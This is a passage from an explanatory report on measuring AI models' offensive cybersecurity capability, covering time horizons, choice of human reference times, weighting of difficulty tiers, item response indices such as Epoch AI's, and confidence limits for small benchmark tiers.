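An evaluator may have good reason to prefer the 80% horizon to the longer 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to 50 mathematical programming puzzles. Only three or four of them took people longer than the leading models' 50% horizons, so the estimates of those horizons depended on few problems. Claude Opus 4.6's could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.8 to 9.3 hours. The leading models' 80% horizons, which were 1 to 1.35 hours, were based on many more problems.

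To measure progress, evaluators plot the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fit a straight line. The doubling time is how long the fitted horizon takes to double, and it depends on the fit as well as on the models. In the Project Euler study, the record 50% horizon rose 47-fold in 345 days. The first and last points alone give a doubling time of 62 days, but a line fitted to all seven record-setting models gives about 75 days.

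### Horizons for hacking

Two of the earliest cyber horizons appeared within a few weeks of each other in 2025 and differed by a factor of ten.

The longer one came from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) invited outside teams to enter AI agents in two competitions run by Hack The Box. They couldn't use the first to estimate a horizon because four of the seven agents solved 19 of its 20 challenges. The second, the 2025 edition of Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. The best agent there solved 20 challenges and finished 859th. Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour of effort from a median participant.

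Petrov and Volkov used a better measure of human solve time than Cybench had for the previous year's contest. Hack The Box measures the time from when a participant first opens a challenge, by downloading its files or starting its server, to when they submit the flag. This excludes time spent on other challenges beforehand but includes breaks. People who give up have no solve time, so the median probably describes only those who succeeded. The median participant may also be a typical member of a strong group rather than a typical entrant, because Petrov and Volkov label the graph behind the one-hour estimate "top 1% human teams".

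The shorter horizon comes from *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025). Peters, a software engineer who paid for the tests himself, combined five datasets containing 552 tasks. About two-thirds were short exercises in writing terminal commands, many of which take an expert only seconds. The other 190 were CTF challenges: 100 from a suite for beginners, 50 from NYU CTF Bench and the 40 in Cybench. Each model attempted each task once, with a limit of 15 or 25 tool calls on the CTF challenges. Peters found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes and that horizons had doubled roughly every five months.

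The small o4-mini had a slightly longer horizon than the larger o3, which Peters thought was probably noise, given the single attempts and the shortage of long tasks. The human times were also weak, because only Cybench had times from real competitors. Peters estimated most of the others with help from an AI model, using Cybench's first-solve times as reference points for the CTF challenges.

AISI had more resources. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which it published in May 2026, reports that it timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, with models allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. A horizon grows almost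 threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one.

The 4.7-month doubling time doesn't depend on any one model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out each model in turn. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks over a similar period. The agreement between different sets of tasks is some reassurance that the pace isn't specific to one suite.

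Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend, but AISI couldn't say by how much because its suite had too few hard tasks. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them, and with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. The models failed too rarely for AISI to estimate the task length at which their success rate drops to 80%.

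Without the token limit, AISI says, success rates are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. Applying the same limit to every model also makes their horizons comparable, which is necessary for measuring a trend. However, the limit makes the horizons understate what the models can do. The horizons also partly measure token efficiency, since a model that learns to solve the same challenge with fewer tokens will get a longer horizon.

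AISI has reported its later results in other forms. Its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models used success rates by tier. Its simulated networks are harder than the suite, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives AISI's estimate that the 32-step corporate attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed that attack in 6 of 10 attempts. This does not give the model a 20-hour horizon, because the attack is only one task and AISI leaves its simulated networks out of the horizon calculation for having too few of them. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, a result that also came without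 a horizon.

### Do first-solve times shrink horizons?

A reader of Peters's study objected that first-solve times measure the fastest group, and that a typical expert would take longer. If so, the six-minute horizon was too short. Peters agreed, and added that first-solve times might explain much of the gap between his six minutes and the hour or so that METR had found for software, because they had also anchored his other CTF estimates. He gave other explanations for the gap, including that one wrong step can make an attack fail completely, often with little feedback, whereas a programmer gets error messages and can try to fix the problem.

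In the formula, the model's chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to t. If a typical professional takes four times as long as the winning team on every challenge, using the professional's times makes every t and every fitted horizon four times as large. The slope stays the same, and so does the doubling time, because every model's horizon grows by the same factor. So first-solve times could make horizons ten times too short without affecting the trend.

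This holds only if the ratio is the same for all challenges. Suppose that whenever the first-solve time doubles, an ordinary professional's time grows by a factor of 2.3. Then a doubling time of five months measured in first-solve time becomes 4.2 months measured in the professional's time. If the professional's time grows more slowly than the first-solve time, the true doubling time is longer than five months.

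Peters has since worked on a study that partly tests the objection. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), he announced that he and Jack Payne would pay a security professional for time estimates and check them against first-solve times where these existed. He describes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* how the work led to a new nonprofit, Lyptus Research, and a study with ten security practitioners. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter *Import AI 452* (2026) that the study covers 291 tasks with times calibrated by the ten practitioners. Lyptus found 50% horizons of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those released since 2024.

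At a five-month doubling time, Peters's six-minute horizon in June 2025 should have grown to about 20 minutes by early 2026. The new study found a horizon roughly nine times as long, while the recent doubling time hardly changed. This is consistent with the objection, since better human times should lengthen the horizon without changing the trend much.

However, the new study also added tasks based on flaws in real software and gave models much larger token budgets. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. Because that effect is so large, nobody can say how much of the ninefold difference comes from the human times. Some of the gain from the larger budget may itself come from having a second try, since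 an unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, says that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed.

The same summary lists the Cybench challenges in the Lyptus study as taking between 37 minutes and 6.3 hours, compared with first-solve times of 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. The study may have used only some of the 40 challenges, so the narrower range isn't firm evidence, but it fits the suspicion that first-solve times are too short for easy challenges and too long for hard ones. If that is right, the objection holds for the short challenges that set Peters's horizon in 2025, but it would not hold for a model good enough to work on the longest ones.

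### Choosing the human reference group

The four cyber studies give different answers to the question of whose time counts, and they differ in most other respects as well.

| Study | Whose time | Model's budget | Reliability | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Competition teams, probably strong ones | Up to each entrant | 50% | About 1 hour (March 2025) |
| Peters | Fastest teams, plus estimates based on them | 15 or 25 tool calls on CTF challenges | 50% | About 6 minutes (June 2025) |
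| AISI | Cyber experts, some timed and some estimating | 2.5 million tokens | 80% | 16 minutes (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Lyptus | Ten security practitioners | 2 million tokens | 50% | 3.1 to 3.2 hours (early 2026) |

AISI's 16 minutes is an 80% horizon, which makes it look short beside the others. If the curve for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slope of 1, its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes.

Only Petrov and Volkov varied the reference group while holding everything else fixed. They recalculated the horizon with different percentages of the top human teams as the "experts", and report that it kept a similar order of magnitude. That is mildly reassuring, but the horizon could still differ several-fold, and every team in the comparison had chosen to spend a weekend or more on hacking puzzles. The wider population is much slower. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people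 had eight hours and a chatbot to work on a set of CTF challenges. Novices found the harder challenges very difficult, and so did technical users, some with a background in security. Many challenges have no solve time for people like these, because they would never finish.

The choice affects some summaries more than others. Suppose the four times in the earlier example came from a winning team, and an ordinary professional would take four times as long on each challenge. Switching to the professional's times would raise the time for the hardest challenge solved from 60 minutes to four hours, and the 50% horizon from 80 minutes to more than five hours. The log-weighted score would rise only from 55% to 60%. The score weighted by plain minutes would stay at 7%, and the success rate at 75%.

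First-solve times suit a comparison with the best human attackers, who are a reasonable stand-in for a well-funded criminal or state group. Times from working professionals are better for estimating how much paid labour a model could replace, and are closer to what most readers will imagine when they see a number of hours. A report should therefore name the group in the same sentence as the number. AISI's wording is a good example: with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. If the times come from a competition, "human experts" should become "the fastest team in the contest".

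## Combining tiers into one number

Human solve times are expensive to collect, and many suites have none. An evaluator who has only difficulty tiers can still average the tier scores into an overall score, but must first decide how much weight to give each tier. The weights can change a model's score by 15 points or more, and they sometimes change which of two models scores higher.

### Two ways to average

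Suppose a suite has m tiers. The first has n₁ challenges, on which the model's average score is s₁, the second has n₂ challenges and a score of s₂, and so on. The two averages introduced earlier are then

task-weighted average = (n₁s₁ + … + nₘsₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ)

tier-weighted average = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m

The task-weighted average gives every challenge equal importance, regardless of how many the evaluator happened to collect at each difficulty level. Because the tier-weighted average gives each level equal importance instead, a challenge counts for more in a small tier than in a large one.

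The Pattern Labs tests described earlier, from the OpenAI card for o3 and o4-mini, show the difference.

| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (19 challenges) | 16 solved, 84.2% | 14 solved, 73.7% |
| Medium (13 challenges) | 7 solved, 53.8% | 9 solved, 69.2% |
| Hard (4 challenges) | 0 solved, 0% | 0 solved, 0% |
| Task-weighted average | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| Tier-weighted average | 46.0% | 47.6% |

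Both models solved 23 of the 36 challenges, so their task-weighted averages are identical. The tier-weighted averages are much lower because the four hard challenges, which neither model solved, make up a third of the score instead of a ninth. With so few challenges in the hard tier, solving one of them would have added 8.3 points to a model's tier-weighted average but only 2.8 points to its task-weighted average.

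The tier-weighted average also breaks the tie, putting o4-mini ahead. o3 solved two more easy challenges and o4-mini solved two more medium ones, but each medium challenge counts for more because the medium tier is smaller. The models tie only if the weights of the easy and medium tiers are in the ratio 19 to 13, the ratio of their sizes. Giving the medium tier relatively more weight than that puts o4-mini ahead, and giving it less puts o3 ahead. Which model is better overall therefore depends on how much a user cares about medium challenges relative to easy ones, which the results can't settle.

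Another weakness of a tier-weighted average is that it changes when someone redraws the tiers. If Pattern Labs had merged its medium and hard challenges into one tier of 17, o3 would have scored 41.2% on that tier, and its tier-weighted average would have risen from 46.0% to 62.7%. The task-weighted average would have stayed at 63.9%.

Pattern Labs also grouped the challenges by skill and gave average success rates for three skills. Both models averaged 51% on evading detection. o3 was ahead on simulated network attacks, by 29% to 25%, and o4-mini was ahead on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, by 34% to 29%. These rates are all well below the 64% of challenges solved, presumably because a challenge counts as solved after a single success in several attempts. The card doesn't give the number of challenges for each skill, so readers can't calculate the average success rate over the whole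 suite.

Evaluators can also use other weights, such as human solve times or the points that hacking competitions award. Irregular notes that points can be fixed in advance or can fall as more teams solve a challenge. With falling points, organisers don't have to guess how much a challenge is worth, because the contestants' results determine it.

### How much the task mix matters

The task mix is the share of a suite's challenges in each tier. The table below shows how three invented mixes would change the task-weighted averages for o3 and o4-mini. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 scored 89%, 68% and 59% on the three tiers, and o4-mini scored 80%, 55% and 41%.

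| High-school / collegiate / professional | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 79.7% | 68.6% |
| Equal thirds | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 64.7% | 49.1% |

o3 loses 15 points between the first row and the last without solving a single challenge fewer in any tier's percentage. It stays ahead of o4-mini in every row, as it must, since it has the higher score in all three tiers. But a reader who saw 64.7% for o3 in one report and 68.6% for o4-mini in another would reach the opposite conclusion.

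The OpenAI card doesn't give the sizes of the three tiers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is closest to the true overall rate. With those three numbers, any reader could calculate it. Readers can't work out the sizes from the percentages, because pass@12 gives partial credit for challenges that the model solves only occasionally, so many different sizes could produce the same percentage. If each challenge counted only as solved or unsolved, o3's 89% would be a clue to the tier's size, since it could mean 16 of 18.

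OpenAI openly gave the high-school tier a weight of zero in 2024 by leaving it out of its risk evaluations. This had a large effect on the average for o1, which scored 46% on the high-school tier and 13% on each of the other two. Its average is 13% without the high-school tier, regardless of the sizes of the other two, but would be 33% with a 60/30/10 mix of the three tiers.

### When the better model gets the lower total

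Comparing totals from different mixes of difficulty tiers is most likely to mislead when one model has attempted mostly easy challenges and another mostly hard ones. Suppose two evaluators each test a model on 50 challenges.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 10 (90%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Hard | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| All challenges | 21 of 50 (42%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

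Model A scores ten points higher than Model B on both easy and hard challenges, yet its overall rate is 26 points lower because 80% of A's challenges were hard and 80% of B's were easy. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

The remedy is to apply the same mix to both models. Pooling the two suites gives 50 easy and 50 hard challenges, so a natural choice is to weight the tiers equally:

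Model A: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

Model B: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

With B's mix of four easy challenges to every hard one, A would score 78% and B would score 68%. With A's mix, they would score 42% and 32%. A leads by ten points each time because it leads by ten points in both tiers. The misleading gap of 26 points is the 36 points A lost by having the harder mix, minus the ten it gained by performing better.

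Reweighting works only if the tiers mean the same thing in both suites. A's lead could be more than ten points if its evaluator used a stricter definition of "hard", and B might be the stronger model if B's evaluator did. Reweighting is also impossible for a model with no attempts at hard challenges, because it has no score for that tier.

The reversal can't happen when every model attempts the same challenges, since a model that leads in every tier then leads in the total. Keeping the challenges the same can mean rerunning tasks that a model refuses. When AISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI reran it until the model attempted the task. If AISI had dropped the refused tasks, V4-Pro would have been scored on a different mix of challenges from the models it was compared with.

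### Estimating difficulty and ability together

Often there is no common suite, because developers test their models on different challenges, old suites saturate, and nobody has run the new ones on older models. Item response models can still compare the results if there is enough overlap in the challenges and AI models tested. The time horizons described earlier come from the same family of methods, but there the evaluator supplies each task's difficulty as a human solve time, whereas a full item response model estimates it from the AI models' successes and failures.

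The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation uses the simplest version, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains. Each model has an ability θ and each challenge has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model has an even chance of solving a challenge whose difficulty, δ, equals its ability, θ. Its odds of solving any challenge are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ), where p is its probability of success, so moving from one challenge to a harder one divides every model's odds by the same factor. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

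A small invented example shows how this connects models that never attempted the same challenges. The challenges in each set are equally difficult.

| Model | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| L | 80% | 20% |
| M | Not tested | 50% |
| N | 90% | Not tested |

M and N can be compared only because L attempted both sets. L's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the easier set and 1 to 4 on the harder one, so its odds are 16 times lower on the harder set. The same ratio should hold for M and N. M has even odds on the harder set, so its odds on the easier set should be 16 to 1, a success rate of 94%. N has odds of 9 to 1 on the easier set, so its odds on the harder set should be 9 to 16, a success rate of 36%. M is therefore the stronger model, even though its only published score would be 50% and N's would be 90%.

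CAISI used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4-Pro would solve 32% of CTF Archive, a suite of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, based on running the model on only part of the suite. On CAISI's graphs, a rise of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a challenge by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%.

An item response model still involves some choice about weights. When every model has attempted every challenge equally often, CAISI's version ranks the models by their total number of successes, as the task-weighted average does. It would therefore assign the same ability to o3 and o4-mini, which each solved 23 challenges. The method is useful mainly when some results are missing from the table.

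A more flexible version gives each challenge or benchmark a slope, which measures how sharply success depends on ability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty on its general index of AI capability. A model needs to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on one benchmark, but about 35 points on the other, which has a shallower slope. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models near its difficulty, but worse at separating models far above or below it.

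Both versions assume that a single ability explains a model's results. Zhang and colleagues' Cybench results give reason to doubt this. Their table lists eight models' scores on all 40 challenges, measured as the share of steps completed. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus have nearly the same average, 0.198 and 0.196, but on one web challenge GPT-4o got full marks and Claude 3 Opus got none. One such result could be luck. If the same model kept doing better on web challenges and worse on cryptography, a single ability score would describe neither skill well.

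Challenges that no model solves are another problem. All eight models scored zero on a Cybench reverse-engineering challenge from the Glacier competition. That is evidence that the challenge is hard, but it doesn't show how far beyond the best model it is. The fitting procedure needs an extra assumption to give the challenge a finite difficulty.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

The research group Epoch AI has applied an item response model to cybersecurity on a larger scale. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who used it to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks of all kinds on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, only about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. The formula treats a whole benchmark as if it were one challenge:

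expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, and D and a are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Nobody has to assign weights by hand, because the formula makes some scores more informative than others. A small difference in capability changes a model's expected score about five times as much when that score is near 50% as when it is near 95%. A saturated benchmark therefore has little influence on the comparison between leading models, whereas in a plain average it would pull their scores together.

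Epoch AI collected public results on about 15 cyber benchmarks for *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The benchmarks include Cybench, AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI's professional tier and several tests of exploit development, in which a model receives a known flaw and writes an attack that uses it. Epoch treated AISI's four difficulty levels as separate benchmarks, so the fit estimates how hard each level is for models rather than relying on AISI's labels.

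Epoch AI then drew a straight line through the results since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was ahead of it. Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). A lead of 7 months means a model this capable would have appeared 7 months later at the earlier pace.

These results helped settle a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Some commentators had said it wasn't, but Epoch AI found that some of the results behind this view came from an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, not the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't have shown much of a gap between the two models.

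The index combines scores that measure different things. AISI's levels use the average success rate, OpenAI's professional tier uses pass@12, and Anthropic's test on financial contracts uses pass@8. These differences matter less than they would in a plain average. Extra attempts make a benchmark look easier, but the fitted difficulty largely accounts for this as long as every model took that benchmark under the same rules.

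Impossible tasks are harder to handle because the formula assumes a capable enough model would score 100%. ExploitGym asks models to take control of a target through each of 898 real flaws, but estimates that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as the maximum, so a model that succeeded on 40% of the flaws would enter the index with a score of about 62%. Epoch AI reports that any maximum of 50% or more would have given similar results.

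The index leaves out some relevant evidence. Mythos Preview completed "Cooling Tower", one of AISI's simulated networks, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. This success didn't count because the index used the average number of steps completed, which AISI hadn't published for Mythos Preview. The index also mostly measures exploit development. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and was much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance there. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

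According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, which describes a version with 34 cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as its general one. A graph of the cyber index can therefore show a sudden jump by one model, but not whether hacking ability is improving faster than mathematical ability, or how fast it has improved over several years. Epoch AI also cautions that a value means nothing in isolation, and that values may shift slightly as new results arrive, even for models whose own scores haven't changed.

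Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully capture what a model can do. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Adding axes should improve the fit, but it requires more data and no longer gives a single ranking.

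CAISI's results show how much this can matter for the two models at the centre of the argument.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CTF Archive (285 challenges) | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (41 flaws) | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| Every task counts equally | 64.5% | 66.8% |
| Each benchmark counts equally | 61.4% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.5 led on capture-the-flag challenges by a margin small enough to be chance, and Mythos Preview was well ahead on exploit development. Averaging over tasks puts GPT-5.5 first because most of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, while averaging over benchmarks puts Mythos Preview first. For judging which model is better at writing exploits, the ExploitBench row is a better measure than either average.

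### The case for one number

Putting models in a complete order requires a single score. If one model is better at easy challenges and another at medium ones, the tier scores alone don't determine which ranks higher, and anyone choosing a model or allocating a limited testing budget needs a ranking. A single score also helps readers comparing twenty models, who can't keep track of eighty tier scores.

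A combined score also makes trends easier to follow. A single tier is informative only between the first model that solves any of its challenges and the first that solves nearly all of them. An index that links easy and hard benchmarks can cover a much longer period. Even a plain average over several tiers will usually keep changing after the lowest tier has saturated.

A combined score also leaves a writer less room to choose a convenient result. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 did "comparably or worse" than o1-preview, and attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. On professional challenges, o1 scored 13% and o1-preview 16%. On collegiate challenges, they scored 13% and 25%. Someone defending o1 could quote the professional scores to make the gap look minor, while a critic could quote the collegiate scores to make it look serious. With a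 tier-weighted average, both would quote the same scores, 24% for o1 and 30% for o1-preview.

This protection depends on the rule for choosing the weights. A writer who can pick the weights after seeing the results has even more freedom than one who picks a tier, and readers are less likely to notice. The evaluator should choose the weights before testing, keep them the same across reports, and publish each tier's score and size so that readers can try other weights.

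### The case against

Decisions about risk often depend on the hardest tier, but a combined score can change even when results on that tier don't. With the 60/30/10 mix from earlier, raising o3's high-school score from 89% to 99% would add 6 points to the combined score. Raising its professional score from 59% to 99% would add only 4, although that change would matter far more to anyone worried about skilled attacks.

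Partial credit can have the same effect. ExploitBench awards credit for up to 16 milestones on each flaw, starting with simple ones such as making the program crash. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the most serious milestone, arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

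That assessment also put Kimi K3 on an overall scale of cyber capability, using only its ExploitBench results. The main strength of an item response model is that it can compare a model tested on one benchmark with models tested on several. Its weakness here is that the estimate assumes a model's skill at writing exploits predicts its other skills. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models to reflect the smaller number of tasks, but that interval doesn't cover the possibility that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at exploits compared with its other skills.

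A single score can also hide disagreement between suites. o3 and o4-mini tied in Pattern Labs's count, o3 scored higher in every tier of OpenAI's own suite, and o4-mini had a slightly longer time horizon in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*. This disagreement is more informative than an average of the results would be.

### An average with a check on every tier

AISI's July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models shows how a report can use one number without relying on it entirely. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control. AISI wanted to estimate how long defenders have between the release of a capable closed model and the release of an open-weight one that matches it.

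AISI's main comparison of separate skills used each model's average success rate over 70 tasks. The full suite has 96 tasks, but AISI chose a smaller set that allowed comparisons with earlier models, so the task mix was the same for every model.

| Level | Tasks | Share of task-weighted average | Share of tier-weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 | 26% | 25% |
| Apprentice | 25 | 36% | 25% |
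| Practitioner | 19 | 27% | 25% |
| Expert | 8 | 11% | 25% |

The average counts every task equally, so the expert level has less than half the influence it would have in a tier-weighted average. A model could fall well behind on expert tasks without losing many points overall. AISI dealt with this by checking each level separately. It found that at all four levels GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier.

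The second half of that finding means the choice of weights hardly matters, because two models with similar scores in every tier will have similar averages under any weighting. The evidence is weaker for the expert level, which has 8 tasks, than for the others. AISI matched DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier, but didn't report a level-by-level check, so readers can be less confident that a different weighting would give the same match.

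AISI also repeated the comparison on all 96 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. CAISI used different tasks and an item response model and reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2, placing its cyber capability close to that of Opus 4.6. The two results together are more persuasive than either number alone.

AISI kept its simulated network attacks out of the average. On the 32-step corporate attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI reported the lag as a range of 4 to 7 months, and said the network result was weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than tasks. It could have blended the two kinds of test into a single figure within that range, but this would have hidden from defenders that the open models were further behind on long attacks than on individual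 skills.

AISI also compared costs in the same report, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt, so the task mix changes from pair to pair. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The comparison within each pair is fair because both models did the same tasks. But the two Opus figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 was cheaper to run than Opus 4.6.

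## Judging how certain a tier's score is

Checking every tier separately works only if each one has enough challenges, and the hardest tier usually has the fewest, as it did in the AISI and Pattern Labs tests. The same is true of FrontierCyber, a test in which Irregular asks models to attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that the model solved 5 of 44 easy challenges, 10 of 77 medium, 4 of 67 hard and 0 of 9 in the "Elite" tier, whose score is the most relevant to skilled attacks.

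### What a zero rules out

o3 solved none of Pattern Labs's four hard challenges. Suppose it could solve a share u of all the challenges that might have been in that tier. If the evaluator picked n of them at random, the chance that o3 would fail them all is (1 − u)^n. The larger u is, the less likely this becomes. The upper 95% limit is the value of u at which the chance falls to 2.5%:

u = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

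With four challenges, the limit is 60%, so a model that solves more than half of all such challenges could still have scored zero. The table also gives the limits for a single success, calculated in a similar way.

| Challenges in the tier | Upper limit if the model solves none | Upper limit if it solves one |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 81% |
| 6 | 46% | 64% |
| 7 | 41% | 58% |
| 9 | 34% | 48% |
| 12 | 26% | 38% |
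| 36 | 10% | 15% |

These are exact, or Clopper-Pearson, limits. They use 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side. Someone interested only in the upper limit could put the whole 5% there, which lowers the limit for 0 of 4 to 53%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends two other methods for small suites, the Wilson interval and a Bayesian one. For 0 of 4, the Wilson upper limit is 49%, and the Bayesian limit is 52% if every value of u was equally likely beforehand. With any of these methods, the interval after four failures still covers about half the possible range.

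All of these limits assume that the challenges are a random sample of their tier, which is rarely true. Evaluators take what competitions have published, or choose challenges to cover many skills. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI built a new set of 63 capture-the-flag challenges by looking for ones that GPT-5.3 Codex seldom solved. A low score for GPT-5.3 Codex on that set would mostly reflect how OpenAI chose the challenges, and no formula could turn it into an estimate for professional challenges in general. A tier also provides less evidence than its size suggests when its challenges are similar. If two of the four hard challenges depend on the same trick, a model that fails one will probably fail the other.

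A zero is stronger evidence that a tier is harder than the one below it when the model scored well in the lower tier. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6% of the hard FrontierCyber challenges and none of the nine Elite ones. If the Elite challenges were no harder, it would still have failed all nine 57% of the time, so its zero is hardly evidence that they are harder. GPT-6 Astra, tested later, solved 39% of the hard challenges and, according to Irregular, also solved no Elite ones. Assuming the Elite tier still had about nine challenges, Astra would have failed them all only about 1% of the time if they were no harder, so they probably are harder for Astra.

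### Two sources of error

A tier's score can be wrong by chance in two ways. The model may have been lucky or unlucky in its attempts at a challenge, and the evaluator may have happened to choose challenges that suit the model well or badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives an example of how luck can change a score. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model that can operate a computer, had failed all 16 of its attempts to break into a small simulated network. When OpenAI tested it again with 30 attempts, it succeeded once. OpenAI attributes the better result to the larger number of attempts, which is plausible because a model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 times in a row 58% of the time. Yet that one success raises the reported metric, pass@12, from 0% to 40% under the standard formula.

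More attempts reduce this first kind of error but not the second. Suppose a tier has n challenges with m attempts at each. If V is the variance of the true success rates across challenges, and W is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a challenge's success rate, then

(standard error)² = V / n + W / (nm)

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. The first term comes from the choice of challenges, and the second from chance differences between attempts. If the model solves half the challenges in a tier 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, V is 0.16 and W is 0.09.

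| Challenges | Attempts at each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 14.9 points |
| 8 | 50 | 14.2 points |
| 16 | 5 | 10.5 points |

Doubling the number of challenges in a tier cuts the error in its score by almost a third, while making ten times as many attempts at the same challenges barely reduces it. An evaluator with money for more testing should usually spend it on new challenges, although good hard ones are expensive to write.

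Many published intervals leave out the first term, the variation between problems. In the o3 card, OpenAI calculates 95% intervals for pass@1 with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem but keeps the set of problems fixed. It acknowledges that this captures only the randomness between attempts and can make intervals too narrow when there are few problems. In the example with eight challenges and five attempts, this method would give a standard error of about 4.7 points instead of 14.9. OpenAI repeats the warning in the GPT-5 card, which also describes the procedure for pass@1 but reports capture-the-flag results as pass@12.

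OpenAI adds that the problem is worst when a success rate is close to 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. In the invented table at the start, for example, the model failed all five attempts at challenge F, the only professional one. Any new sample of those attempts contains only failures, so the bootstrap gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the model could never solve a professional challenge.

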